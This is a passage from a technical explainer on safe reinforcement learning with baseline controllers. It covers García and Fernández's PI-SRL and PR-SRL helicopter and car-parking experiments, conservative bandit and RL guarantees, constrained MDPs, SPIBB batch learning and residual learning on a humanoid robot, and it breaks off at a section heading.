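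A different problem arose in SIMBA, where the companies went bankrupt too rarely in 100 episodes for the agent to learn ρ at all. A safe starting policy therefore gives the method little information about risk.

García and Fernández compare the results by Pareto dominance. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on both reward and failures and better on at least one. PI-SRL at its best σ dominates the evolutionary method in three tasks. In the helicopter task, neither dominates, because one earned more reward and the other crashed less. In each task, at least one setting of PI-SRL also dominates the risk-sensitive method at one or more values of ξ.

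PI-SRL had an advantage in this comparison because it could call the controller throughout training, while the other two methods used the controller's behaviour only at the start. The results are therefore good evidence for keeping the controller available, but weaker evidence for the rest of the algorithm. A fairer test of the learning rule would also let the risk-sensitive agent fall back on the controller in unknown states.

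### Why noisy steering cannot replace exploration

García and Fernández normally add noise of 0.1 to the car's steering, slightly more than the best exploration noise, 0.09. The two are also close in pole balancing, at 0.0001 and 0.00009. So it seems possible that the agent could set σ to 0 and learn from the existing noise.

At the normal noise level, an agent with σ at 0 had no collisions but didn't improve on its copy of the controller. With the steering noise at 0.3, a typical error of about 13 degrees, the car kept hitting the wall even though σ was still 0. With even more noise, it crashed in every episode.

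The score rose slightly with the noise at 0.3. The noise pushed the car into unknown states, where the controller steered. When one of these detours turned out to be a good route, the agent stored the new states with the controller's actions. The agent could therefore find better paths, but only ones made up of actions the controller would have chosen.

The agent couldn't improve its existing actions because it recorded its steering output before the noise was added. Suppose it outputs 0.20, the noise changes this to 0.35, and the car parks faster. The TD error is positive, so the agent replaces the stored action with the one it recorded, which is also 0.20. The stored value goes up but the action stays the same. When the agent adds the noise itself, it can store 0.35.

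## What happens when the controller is poor

The helicopter results so far came from a baseline controller that doesn't crash. García and Fernández also ran two experiments with worse policies. They changed the starting policy in 2012, and in 2019 they changed the controller itself, which also acts as the fallback in unknown states.

### Starting from a bad policy

In the 2012 experiment, García and Fernández filled PI-SRL's case base with the near-optimal, poor or very poor policy from the earlier table of crash records, then let the agent explore. They set the exploration noise σ to 0.009, the value that had earned the most reward. They describe changing only the contents of the case base, so the fallback was presumably still the competition's controller.

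Starting from a near-optimal policy tested whether this much noise would make it worse. It didn't, and the agent even seemed to improve slightly. García and Fernández attribute this to the update margin Θ, which stopped the agent from learning from flights much worse than its best.

The margin probably also protected the agent from the fallback controller, whose average penalty was more than five times that of the starting policy. If each step flown by the controller adds its usual 13 penalty points and each step flown by the agent adds 2.3, about 65 controller steps, or six and a half seconds, would push a flight outside the margin. The agent would learn nothing from flights that the controller flew for much of the time.

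An agent that started from the poor policy crashed more during training than one that started from the safe copy, but it still learned a near-optimal policy. An agent that started from the very poor policy improved on it, but crashed many times and levelled off at a worse policy than the agent that started from the poor one. After both bad starts, crashes were most common early in training.

García and Fernández conclude that PI-SRL succeeds even when it starts with a poor controller. This is true of the final reward, but with only one real helicopter, a crash would probably end training before the agent reached that reward.

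### Why the very poor start got stuck

García and Fernández suggest that the agent fell into a local optimum, probably because it began from such a bad policy. They don't explain how, but a plausible reason is that in PI-SRL the agent judges each changed action by what happens next, which depends on the rest of its policy.

When the helicopter drifts away from its target, it has to tilt against the drift and then level out to stop. If the stored actions for tilted states are bad, tilting leads to a worse state, so the agent rejects it. Tilting would help only if the agent also had better actions for levelling out, but the helicopter rarely tilts in the right way, so the agent has few chances to find them.

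Small changes also make learning slow. With σ at 0.009, the average change to a control is about 0.007. The agent therefore needs about 70 accepted changes in the right direction to correct a stored control setting that is 0.5 away from the best one, compared with about seven for a setting that is 0.05 away. The memory holds up to 49,735 cases, so a very poor policy needs a very large number of corrections.

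A flat learning curve could therefore mean that the agent was stuck or improving very slowly. Much longer training at the same σ would help tell the two apart, because a slow agent would eventually get better. The paper doesn't report such a test.

### Flying with a bad controller

In the 2019 experiment, García and Fernández replaced the controller with a poor policy and then with a very poor one. They trained agents with PI-SRL and with PR-SRL, setting the steepness k to 6. As in 2012, the poor policy crashed occasionally and the very poor one constantly. Unlike the usual controller, both policies were stochastic, so they could choose different actions in the same state.

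Both algorithms still learned a near-optimal policy with the poor controller, but performed much worse with the very poor one. PR-SRL then crashed far less than PI-SRL, and less than the two controllers alone, but it no longer avoided crashes completely. The crash-free results at k = 6 therefore depended on a safe controller as well as on the value of k.

An agent can crash less than the controller it relies on, even while adding noise to its actions, probably because PR-SRL learns only from flights that score close to the best so far. If crashes lower the score enough, the memory fills with the controller's better flights, and the agent repeats those. A stochastic controller may even help, because it sometimes chooses a better action than usual by chance, and the agent can store it.

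PR-SRL did better than PI-SRL even though it normally calls the controller more often, which should be a drawback when the controller is poor. One possible reason is that PR-SRL calls the controller earlier, when even a poor one may still recover. Another is that PI-SRL normally begins by copying the controller's actions without checking how well the flight went, whereas PR-SRL applies the update margin from the beginning. The experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

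In PR-SRL, the controller supplies the first cases as well as serving as the fallback, so a bad controller also produces a bad starting policy. Results with a poor controller therefore don't isolate the effect of a bad fallback. An experiment could separate the two effects by filling the memory with cases copied from a safe controller and using the poor controller only in unknown states. Neither paper reports this combination. The later walking experiment by García and Shafie used a safe policy on its real robot, so the evidence about poor controllers comes from simulation.

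A very poor controller also causes trouble for an engineer who discards every failed flight, as the previous section recommended. Until the controller completes a flight, PR-SRL's memory stays empty and the controller flies every step. If it completes only one flight in 20 (an invented figure), the agent will crash 19 times on average before it can store anything. Accepting failed flights would fill the memory sooner, but with behaviour that leads to crashes, so the engineer would do better to repair the controller first.

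### Distance from the error states

García and Fernández attribute the number of crashes to the distance between the known states and the error states. Exploration noise pushes the helicopter slightly off its path. This only changes the flight slightly if the path stays well inside the crash limits, but the same amount of noise can cause a crash if the path runs close to a limit.

The fallback can't always prevent a crash. It normally has a chance to act because the helicopter passes through unknown states on its way to an error state. But if the known region extends to the crash limits, the helicopter can go from a known state to a crash in a single step. García and Fernández acknowledge that failures are then unavoidable. They suggest adding a way to detect known states that can lead directly to an error state, but PR-SRL doesn't include one.

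The equations for the car-parking task give an estimate of how much the distance matters. With σ at 0.09, a typical change in steering turns the car by about 1 degree per step. Over 20 steps, or 10 metres, these turns add up to a typical sideways drift of 0.47 metres, if nothing corrects them and the task's own steering noise is left out.

If an obstacle is 1 metre to one side of the path, the chance that the car has drifted that far towards it is just under 2 per cent. At half a metre, it is 14 per cent. With σ at 0.0009, the typical drift is only 5 millimetres, so either distance is ample. These figures leave out the stored actions' dependence on the car's position, which corrects some of the drift, so they aren't predictions. But they show that halving the distance can make a collision about eight times as likely.

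In the helicopter task, pursuing higher rewards leads the agent away from danger, because the reward is highest when the helicopter is motionless and level at the target, far from every crash limit. When the agent started with a poor or very poor controller, its known states were close to the limits at first. They moved away as the agent improved, and crashes became rarer. The same happened in pole balancing.

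In the car parking task, the agent's better routes passed closer to the obstacle than the controller's path did. Before training, an engineer should therefore assess whether better policies are likely to be closer to the error states than the controller's path.

PI-SRL and PR-SRL also add the same amount of noise whether or not the known state is close to a limit. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the noise as the danger grows. Its method mixes the agent's action with that of a safe controller instead of switching between them at the last moment. If the controller's share of the mixture is λ, the standard deviation of the noise is multiplied by 1 − λ. But the controller has the most influence where the danger is greatest, so a poor one would do the most harm there.

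### Four ways in which a controller can be poor

The word "poor" covers several faults, and each affects a different part of exploration.

A low average reward means that the agent starts from a worse policy and has more to learn. Fairly good evidence suggests that, at least within the range tested, this lengthens training more than it hurts final performance. The safe copy's penalty was about six times the near-optimal policy's, but neither crashed, and agents that started from either one ended up flying close to optimally. An agent that started from the near-optimal policy also did well with a fallback that scored much worse. The experiments didn't test a controller that was perfectly safe but scored as badly as the very poor policy, so it isn't clear whether such a controller would also leave the agent stuck.

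A high failure rate matters most while the controller is flying. On PR-SRL's first flight, the chance of a crash is the controller's own crash rate. The 2012 results partly separate the effect of a high failure rate from that of a low average reward, because the poor policy scored only slightly below the safe copy but led to more crashes during training. However, the poor policy's states were also closer to the crash limits, so the comparison can't show whether its own failures or its small safety margin caused the extra crashes.

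A controller that operates too close to the error states limits how much noise the agent can safely add. Pole balancing is the best test of this in the two papers, because failures became rarer as the known states moved away from the error states, while the controller and σ stayed the same. The agent's actions also improved during that time, so the drop in failures may not be due to distance alone.

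The last fault is that the controller cannot recover from unfamiliar states, which matters once the agent has left the known region. Neither helicopter experiment isolates this fault, because the fallback presumably stayed the same in the 2012 experiment, and in the 2019 experiment it changed along with everything else the controller does.

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Daneshmand and colleagues trained simulated robots to walk and run, with a separate recovery controller that takes over whenever the robot leaves a region the designer considers safe and steers it back towards standing upright. On Ant, a four-legged robot, 8.7 per cent of these takeovers ended in a fall, more than 40 times the rate on HalfCheetah, the running task mentioned earlier. At these rates, the chance that ten takeovers in a row succeed is about 40 per cent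 on Ant and 98 per cent on HalfCheetah.

An unreliable fallback can still be useful. On the Ant task, SafeExplorer had 43 times fewer falls during training than PPO, a standard learning algorithm. But the task was difficult to learn, and none of the five comparison methods reached the target score in any of ten runs.

SafeExplorer further protects against a bad recovery controller by imitating its actions only when the recovery succeeded. PR-SRL evaluates the flight as a whole, so if the controller recovers clumsily during an otherwise good flight, the agent stores the clumsy actions along with the rest.

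### Deciding whether a controller is good enough

The two García and Fernández papers list what a controller must be able to do, but they don't give a procedure for checking it. An engineer could test a helicopter controller in these steps:

1. Fly the controller alone, in the full range of wind that the agent will meet. Reject it if it crashes.
2. In the same flights, find the highest fraction of a crash limit that any variable reached. If this is often more than about half, improve the controller before adding any noise. (The cut-off is a matter of judgement.)
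3. In a simulator, start from states recorded in those flights and add noise to the controls until the helicopter is farther than θ from every recorded state. Then hand over to the controller. Record whether it crashes, how close it comes to a limit and how long it takes to return to a known state.
4. Repeat the third step with random actions in place of the controller's. The controller should crash much less often, since being safer than random actions is the minimum that García and Fernández require.
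5. Begin training with a very small σ and with k at 1. Count every flight that goes beyond half of a crash limit as a failure, even if the helicopter recovers.

The third step is the most important because it tests the controller in unfamiliar states. The noise should be strong enough to produce some difficult recoveries. If the helicopter is always slow and level when the controller takes over, a high success rate is weak evidence that the controller can recover from harder states.

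The controller has to succeed in nearly every takeover. PI-SRL encountered about 667 unknown states per flight. If these came in groups of ten, the controller would take over about 67 times per flight. Even if only one takeover in 1,000 failed, about 6 per cent of flights would end in a crash.

To put an upper limit of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate, the Wilson formula requires 3,840 recovery tests without a failure. At ten seconds each, these take about 11 hours of simulated flight. But a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would still cause far too many crashes, and a simulator may not reproduce the real helicopter accurately. The tests are therefore better at rejecting bad controllers than at proving that a good one is safe.

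### Warning signs during training

A controller that passes these tests can still prove inadequate once the agent starts exploring. For every crash and near miss, the program should record whether the agent or the controller was flying in the few seconds beforehand. If the controller had already taken over, either it can't recover from such states or it took over too late. If the agent was flying through known states, σ is probably too large for the distance between those states and the crash limits, and replacing the controller would not fix that.

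In PR-SRL, it also helps to measure how much of the flying the controller does, since this share should fall as the memory fills. If that share stays high, too few flights may be passing the update margin, or the agent may keep leaving the known region.

The length of each takeover matters too. A controller may keep the helicopter in the air for minutes but fail at the second part of its job, which is to return the helicopter to a known state. The helicopter doesn't crash, but the agent gets no practice during the takeover.

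The engineer should also check the stored states every few hundred flights. If they move towards the crash limits, accidents may become more common even while the reward rises, as in car parking. In the helicopter task, better flying should lead away from the limits, so drifting towards them suggests that the agent is storing bad flights.

If a learned policy still scores below the controller after long training, something is clearly wrong. A score that levels off above the controller's is harder to interpret, because the agent may be stuck in a local optimum or may have little left to learn. The usual remedy for a local optimum is to raise σ, but if the known states are close to the error states, more noise will mainly cause more crashes, so it is safer to start again with a better controller.

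## Guarantees stated relative to the controller

Even ten crash-free training runs don't prove that PR-SRL is safe. Other researchers have proved guarantees for agents that learn with a baseline controller, usually by limiting how much worse the agent may perform than the controller.

These guarantees can apply to every episode, to the running total, or only to the final policy. Suppose a baseline earns 10 points per episode and the designer tolerates a loss of 10 per cent. An agent that follows the baseline for five episodes and then tries a policy that earns 4 has 54 points after six episodes, exactly 90 per cent of the baseline's 60. This satisfies a guarantee about the running total but violates one about every episode, which requires at least 9 points each time. A guarantee about only the final policy places no limit on what happens during learning.

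### Saving up for exploration

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) proves a guarantee about the running total of reward. In its example, a company manager wants to try new versions of a web page but can't afford to lose more than 10 per cent of current revenue at any point. This is a bandit problem because each version has an unknown average payoff, and showing one doesn't change what the others will earn later.

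If the existing page earns μ₀ per round on average, and the version shown in round s earns μ(s), the constraint after every round t is

μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α)tμ₀

where α is the share of revenue that the manager is willing to lose. The left side minus the right side is the budget. Each round with the existing page adds αμ₀ to it, and each round with a version that earns less than (1 − α)μ₀ uses some of it up.

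Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, repeats these steps:

1. For each version, it calculates a range that very probably contains the true average payoff.
2. It selects the version whose range has the highest upper end.
3. It calculates what the budget would be after showing that version, using the lower end of the range for every new version.
4. If the result is not negative, it shows the selected version. Otherwise, it shows the existing page.

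At first, the lower end of every new version's range is zero, so with α at 0.1 the algorithm shows the existing page for nine rounds and explores in the tenth.

Wu and colleagues measure the cost of this caution by the regret, which is the total reward lost compared with always using the best option. With K new versions and n rounds, the regret is at most proportional to

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀)

where L grows only logarithmically with n. The first term is the regret of the ordinary algorithm without the constraint, and the second is the price of the guarantee. A simpler strategy, which saves the whole budget before it explores at all, multiplies the first term by 1/(αμ₀) instead. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, μ₀ is 0.5 and α is 0.1, that makes the regret 20 times as large. Wu and colleagues also proved that their own result is close to the best possible, because in the worst case any algorithm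 that keeps the constraint has a regret of at least some multiple of K/(αμ₀).

### A better baseline can allow less exploration

Suppose α is 0.1 and every exploratory episode earns at least 4 points. The number of exploratory episodes that the budget allows then depends on how much the baseline earns:

| Baseline earns | Required average | Saved per baseline episode | Used per exploratory episode | Exploration allowed |
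|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | one episode per baseline episode |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 5 | one episode per five baseline episodes |

If a baseline episode returns b and an exploratory episode returns e, each baseline episode allows up to αb / ((1 − α)b − e) exploratory ones. If e is at least (1 − α)b, there is no limit on exploration.

The stronger baseline allows less exploration, but each episode run with it also loses fewer points relative to the best possible policy. Suppose that policy earns 12 points per episode. To be allowed 100 exploratory episodes, the agent must run 100 episodes with the weaker baseline, each 7 points below the best, or 500 with the stronger one, each 2 points below. The total losses are 700 and 1,000 points, so the agent loses more with the stronger baseline. If the best policy earned 11 points, the losses would be 600 and 500, with the stronger baseline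 losing less.

Wu and colleagues also give a more detailed version of the regret bound, in which the price of the guarantee includes, for each new option i, the term

(6L / αμ₀) × Δ₀ / max(Δᵢ, Δ₀ − Δᵢ)

Here Δ₀ is the gap between the baseline and the best option, and Δᵢ is the gap between option i and the best option. In the example where the best policy earns 12, a better baseline increased the reward lost during learning. This seems surprising because a better baseline raises μ₀, the baseline's level, in the denominator and lowers Δ₀ in the numerator.

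The difference arises because the proof substitutes an exploratory episode's full distance from the best option for the budget the episode actually uses. In the example, that distance is 8 points with either baseline, but the budget used is 0.5 points with the weaker baseline and 5 with the stronger one. The bound is valid in both cases but much looser for the weaker baseline, so an engineer can't use it to choose between two controllers.

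The calculation also assumes a known lower bound of 4 on the reward from an exploratory episode. If the only known bound is that rewards can't be negative, e must be 0. The formula then allows one exploratory episode per nine baseline episodes, whatever the baseline earns.

### From web pages to flights

A company that goes back to its old web page immediately earns its old revenue again. But if an agent leaves a helicopter drifting far from its target, the controller will collect less reward than usual for a while after it takes over. An action can look safe at one step and still lead to a state from which even the baseline can't satisfy the constraint. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) had to handle this problem when extending the idea from bandits to reinforcement learning in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*.

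The problem is much easier when the task has episodes of fixed length, because each one starts afresh. Before each episode, the agent finds the policy that would be best under optimistic assumptions about the environment, then estimates that policy's reward under pessimistic ones. If the budget can cover the pessimistic estimate, the agent uses the new policy for the whole episode; otherwise, it uses the baseline.

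The guarantee applies to expected reward, not the reward the agent actually receives. Garcelon and colleagues explain that no algorithm could guarantee the latter, since even the optimal policy can fall behind the baseline by chance.

For bandits, a guarantee about actual rewards is possible if the baseline's reward is fixed and no reward is negative. A second algorithm by Wu and colleagues explores only if its total reward would still meet the guarantee after a round with zero reward. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) also constrains the actual reward and assumes that the baseline's reward is known and constant.

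Garcelon and colleagues proved that the number of episodes the baseline has to fly is at most proportional to

H⁵S²A ln(T/δ) / (αb(Δ + αb))

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and T is the total number of steps. The guarantee may fail with probability δ. The baseline's expected reward per episode is b, and its gap to the best policy is Δ. If every episode has the same starting state, each baseline episode loses Δ, so the total loss is this number times Δ. It shrinks as b rises and as the gap closes. (The published regret bound leaves out the factor Δ, which makes it needlessly pessimistic for a baseline close to the optimum.)

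A version of the method for tasks without episodes was tested on a simulated warehouse that holds up to six items. The baseline averaged a reward of 0.565 per step, compared with 0.603 for the best policy. The conservative agent satisfied the constraint at every value of α tested. An ordinary agent learned faster but violated the constraint a significant share of the time in the first 15,000 of 70,000 steps, especially when α was small.

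The helicopter task doesn't fit this theory as it stands, because the proofs assume rewards between 0 and some maximum and a baseline with a positive expected reward. With α at 0.1, the formula would require an average of 0.9 × −78,036, or about −70,232, which is better than the controller's own score. Each flight by the controller would then reduce the budget instead of adding to it.

Adding a constant to every reward makes the formula valid but almost useless. The largest penalty inside the crash limits is about 1,750 points per step, so adding 1,750 makes every ordinary reward positive. The controller's total becomes 10.42 million, so the tolerated loss of 10 per cent is 1.04 million. An agent could average −1.12 million on the original scale and still satisfy the constraint, though its penalty would be ten times that of the very poor policy. For a task like this, the engineer should state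 the tolerated loss in points instead of as a percentage.

### Limiting a separate cost

A guarantee about reward protects the helicopter only to the extent that the reward reflects danger. Constrained reinforcement learning instead uses a separate cost signal, as the CRAX test tasks do, and requires the expected total cost of an episode to stay below a limit, τ. For the helicopter, the cost could be 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, so the expected total cost would be the probability of a crash.

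The limit also restricts what the agent can eventually learn. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) points out that conservative exploration constrains the learning algorithm, while constrained learning restricts the optimal policy. In the car parking task, a conservative agent could eventually take the shortest route past the obstacle, but a constrained agent could never take it if it exceeded the cost limit.

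*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the agent knows a baseline whose expected cost, c₀, is strictly below the limit, τ. The algorithm, OptPess-LP, uses only the baseline until a pessimistic estimate of the baseline's cost falls below the midpoint between c₀ and τ. After that, it chooses the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit.

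With high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, including the first. Over K episodes, the main term of the regret bound is proportional to

(H³ / (τ − c₀)) × √(S³AK)

The difference τ − c₀ is the slack, the distance between the safety limit and the baseline's own cost.

### Why slack matters and average reward does not

The slack is the amount of extra risk that the agent can take. Suppose the limit is a 10 per cent chance of a crash per flight, and the agent must assume that an untested policy will certainly crash. It can still try that policy by choosing at random, before each flight, whether to use it or the baseline. If the baseline crashes in 2 per cent of flights, the agent can choose the untested policy about 8.2 per cent of the time. If the baseline crashes in 9 per cent, it can do so only 1.1 per cent of the time.

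The slack is 8 percentage points in the first case and 1 in the second, so the main term of the bound is eight times as large in the second. The average loss per episode falls with the square root of the number of episodes, so the second agent needs 64 times as many episodes for the same guarantee on its average loss.

This bound doesn't include the baseline's average reward, because the constraint applies only to cost. A controller that hovers far from the target but well inside the crash limits would score badly and still leave plenty of slack, more than one that scores well but sometimes crashes.

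In practice, the baseline's reward matters if the agent keeps using the baseline for a long time. In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented OptPess-LP and found it so conservative about costs that it used the baseline for long stretches. Their own algorithm, DOPE, encourages exploration by adding a reward bonus for rarely tried actions and planning with the most favourable model of the environment that fits the data. This reduces the bound by a factor of √S, or ten for a task with 100 states, and DOPE also learned faster in their simulations.

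Both algorithms assume the baseline's cost is known, although Liu and colleagues also describe a way to relax this assumption. An engineer usually has to estimate the cost from test flights. By the earlier calculation, the crash rate could be as high as 7.1 per cent after 50 crash-free flights, but only about 0.4 per cent after 1,000. The slack below a 10 per cent limit therefore grows from 2.9 percentage points to 9.6, which gives the agent more room to explore even though the controller hasn't changed.

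Someone with one real helicopter would want a limit of zero crashes. But if the baseline never crashes, the slack is also zero, and the bound becomes infinite. This makes sense because an agent that may take no risk can't try anything it doesn't already know is safe. In this field, "zero violation" means only that the expected cost stays within the limit. With a limit of 1 per cent, an agent could meet the guarantee and still crash an average of 50 times in 5,000 flights.

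The engineer could base the cost on near misses instead, for example by counting the steps in which any variable is beyond half its crash limit. If the controller averages 5 such steps per flight and the cost limit is 20, the slack is 15 steps. The agent can then explore, but the guarantee no longer covers crashes directly.

The proofs also assume a finite number of states and actions. Dividing each of the helicopter's 12 state variables into ten intervals gives 10¹² states, and dividing its four controls in the same way gives 10,000 actions. Without constants and logarithms, DOPE's bound falls below the largest possible loss only after more than 10⁴³ flights. The bounds show which properties of a baseline matter, but they can't predict how long a helicopter will take to learn.

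### Protecting the reward in every episode

*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applies the stricter kind of guarantee to reward. With high probability, the policy used in every episode has an expected reward of at least γ, a minimum set below the baseline's expected reward. The difference, κ, is the loss in points that the designer tolerates.

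An agent with this constraint can't use surplus reward from earlier episodes to offset poor ones later. If the baseline earns 5 per episode and the required average is 4.5, the agent is 50 points above the requirement after 100 baseline episodes. A guarantee about the running total would then allow 11 episodes that earn nothing, but a guarantee about every episode rules out any policy expected to earn less than 4.5.

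Li and colleagues' algorithm, StepMix, avoids this problem by mixing policies within an episode. At each step, a mixed policy takes the baseline's action with some probability and otherwise follows the optimistic policy, much as π-reuse does. StepMix chooses the mixture so that even a pessimistic estimate of the episode's reward stays above γ. PR-SRL also mixes at each step, but it does not check the episode's expected reward.

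The regret bound for StepMix is proportional to

√(H³SAK) + H³SAΔ₀/κ²

where Δ₀ is again the baseline's gap to the best policy. The first term is the best that any algorithm can achieve without the constraint. The guarantee only adds a second term, whereas in the bounds for OptPess-LP and DOPE, a small slack multiplies the term that grows with the number of episodes.

Li and colleagues compare the second term, which has κ² in the denominator, with a lower bound that has κ(κ + Δ₀) instead. Yang and colleagues proved that bound in 2022 for the easier, cumulative guarantee. The ratio between the two is 1 + Δ₀/κ, which depends on the baseline, although Li and colleagues describe the difference as a small constant factor. In the earlier example, where the best policy earns 12, the ratio is 3 for the baseline that earns 10 and 15 for the one that earns 5.

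A guarantee for each episode still concerns an average, so it can't ensure that a robot isn't damaged while it learns to walk, although they give this as a reason that the guarantee is more practical. If the baseline earns 5 and an exploratory policy earns 4, an agent could toss a coin before each episode to choose between them. Its expected reward would be 4.5 in every episode, which satisfies the constraint, but half of its episodes would earn 4. Similarly, a policy with a small chance of destroying the robot can have a high enough expected reward to satisfy the constraint.

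### When nobody knows a safe policy

Bura and colleagues consider a known safe policy necessary if the constraint must hold from the first episode, because the agent starts with no data for finding one. Researchers have weakened this requirement in two ways.

The first is to allow some violations. In a second algorithm by Liu and colleagues, the agent knows that a strictly safe policy exists and knows its cost, but doesn't know the policy itself. The agent begins with a stricter limit than the real one and relaxes that limit as it learns. The total violation then stays below a fixed number, however long the agent continues.

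For a small task with 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps per episode and a slack of 1, that number is about 200 million, again without constants and logarithms. An episode can exceed the limit by at most 10, so the bound would allow at least 20 million episodes of the worst possible behaviour. The bound also applies only to the running total of the cost, so episodes well below the limit can offset others that exceed it.

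The second way is to extract a safe policy from recorded data. Li and colleagues extended StepMix to an agent that has no baseline policy, only a record of an unknown safe policy's behavior. The agent first builds an approximately safe baseline from the record and then uses it as before. They proved that similar guarantees hold if the record is large enough. This would help an engineer who has years of flight logs from a controller that no longer runs. But a safe controller must have produced the logs, and the copies tested in the PI-SRL experiments show how much can go wrong when an agent reconstructs a controller from recordings.

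### Improving a policy from recordings alone

An agent can also avoid exploration by learning only from recorded data, which is called batch reinforcement learning. The main danger is that the agent may overestimate an action that succeeded by luck. If the recordings contain a single sharp turn, and it succeeded only because of a favourable gust, the agent may overestimate how well sharp turns work in general.

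*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) prevents this by copying the baseline wherever data are scarce. Its method, SPIBB, counts how often each action was recorded in each state. If the count is below a threshold, N∧, the new policy takes that action with the same probability as the baseline. It gives the remaining probability to whichever well-recorded action looks best.

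Suppose in some state the baseline turns left 50 per cent of the time, goes straight 30 per cent and turns right 20 per cent, and the recordings contain very few right turns. The new policy keeps turning right 20 per cent of the time. If going straight looks better than turning left, it goes straight the other 80 per cent. A variant of the method can reduce the share of right turns if they look bad, but can never increase that share. The variant often did better in tests, but the safety proof doesn't cover it.

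The guarantee applies only to the final policy. With probability 1 − δ, that policy's expected return is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) × √((2/N∧) ln(2SA·2^S / δ)) − (estimated improvement)

V is the largest possible return, γ is the discount factor, and the estimated improvement is how much better the new policy performs than the baseline in a model built from the recordings. A higher threshold strengthens the guarantee, but the agent copies more of the baseline and has less room to improve.

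The theorem requires far more data than the experiments used. One test task is a grid with 25 states and 4 actions, where γ is 0.95, the baseline scores 0.4 and the best policy scores 0.6. Even if the estimated improvement were the full 0.2, guaranteeing no loss with 95 per cent confidence would take a threshold of about 8.2 million observations for each action in each state. Laroche and colleagues tried thresholds such as 10 and 20. The evidence that SPIBB is safe at those thresholds is therefore experimental, as it is for PR-SRL, though it comes from many more runs.

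### Tests with good and bad baselines

Laroche and colleagues repeated their small experiments 100,000 times, each time with a new set of recordings. They reported the mean score and the average of the worst 1 per cent of runs, since a good mean can conceal a few very bad runs. On the grid, an ordinary batch algorithm improved on the baseline on average but quite often learned a catastrophic policy. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline even in the worst 1 per cent of runs, except when it combined a low threshold with only ten recorded episodes.

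The experiments used randomly generated tasks with 50 states and 4 actions. The baseline's quality was varied by setting its score a fraction η of the way from a completely random policy's score to the optimal policy's score, with η between 0.1 and 0.9.

With a bad baseline (η = 0.1), almost any method could improve on it safely. The ordinary algorithm did better than SPIBB with few recordings, because SPIBB copied too much of the baseline, but SPIBB caught up as the data grew. With a very good baseline (η = 0.9), the ordinary algorithm still did fairly well on average, but Laroche and colleagues judged only SPIBB safe in the worst 1 per cent of runs.

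"Safe" allows for a small loss. A score of −0.5 still counts as good here, on a scale where the baseline is 0 and the optimal policy is 1. When η is 0.9, the baseline is 90 per cent of the way from random to optimal, and a policy that scores −0.5 is still 85 per cent of the way.

These results seem to contradict the helicopter experiments, in which very poor controllers caused the most trouble, but the two used different measures. Laroche and colleagues scored only the final policy, so a bad baseline was easy to beat. If a bad controller had to fly a real helicopter to produce the recordings, its crashes would happen before SPIBB began, and the guarantee wouldn't cover them.

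They also tested a neural-network version of SPIBB on a simulated helicopter, which had to fly to a target area without exceeding a maximum speed. This task is simpler than hovering, with only nine actions, but its states are continuous, so the program can't count exact repeats. Instead, each recorded state with the same action adds 1 − d to the count if its distance d from the current state is less than 1, and nothing otherwise. Three recordings at distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.3 give a count of 0.8 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.3.

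PI-SRL treats a state as known after one nearby case, but SPIBB needs several recordings of the same action, so it is less likely to rely on an action that succeeded once by luck. Over 300 runs, an ordinary neural-network learner did considerably worse than the baseline. SPIBB improved the mean score with a threshold as low as 1, but needed at least 8 to also improve the average of the worst 10 per cent of runs.

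SPIBB can only reproduce a controller that always takes the same action in a given state, because the count for every other action in the recordings is zero. The bad baselines in the random tasks were highly random, so they tried many actions, which probably made them easier to improve. The usual helicopter controller isn't random. An engineer could add noise to its actions while recording, but those flights would carry some of the risk of exploration, and SPIBB's guarantee doesn't cover them.

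## Other ways to learn from the same controller

At each step of PR-SRL, either the baseline controller or the agent chooses the action. Other methods combine the controller's and the agent's actions, or let the controller act only at certain times or in certain places. The methods also differ in whether the learned policy still needs the controller after training.

### Adding a correction to the controller's action

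In residual learning, the controller acts at every step and the agent learns a correction:

a = a_c + a_r

Here a_c is the controller's action and a_r is the agent's correction. The agent receives a_c before it chooses a_r, and the machine executes a_c + a_r. Neither the controller nor the agent can fully override the other, but the engineer can limit the size of the correction. The controller remains part of the final policy, so it must keep running after training.

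Groups led by Tom Silver and Tobias Johannink introduced the method in 2018 and 2019. In recent work, the controller is often a neural network that has learned to imitate people. *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (Ankile, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used such a controller to train a physical humanoid robot with two arms and five-fingered hands.

Each action sets 29 joint positions, and the controller plans 30 steps at a time. An agent improving the whole plan would have to choose 870 numbers at once. The correction changes only the 29 numbers for the current step, and the agent can base it on what has happened since the controller made its plan. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise.

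In the first task, the robot picked up an object and put it in a container. The controller had learned from about 1,000 demonstrations with four objects, but it succeeded in only 14 per cent of attempts with the hardest one, a small woolly ball. After 134 training attempts with the ball, or about 15 minutes of robot movement, the success rate rose to 64 per cent. In the second task, the robot passed a package from one hand to the other before putting it down. The success rate rose from 23 to 64 per cent after 343 attempts, or about 76 minutes. To compare the old and new policies fairly, Ankile and colleagues started both from the same positions and hid from the evaluator which one was running.

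### How safe was the physical training?

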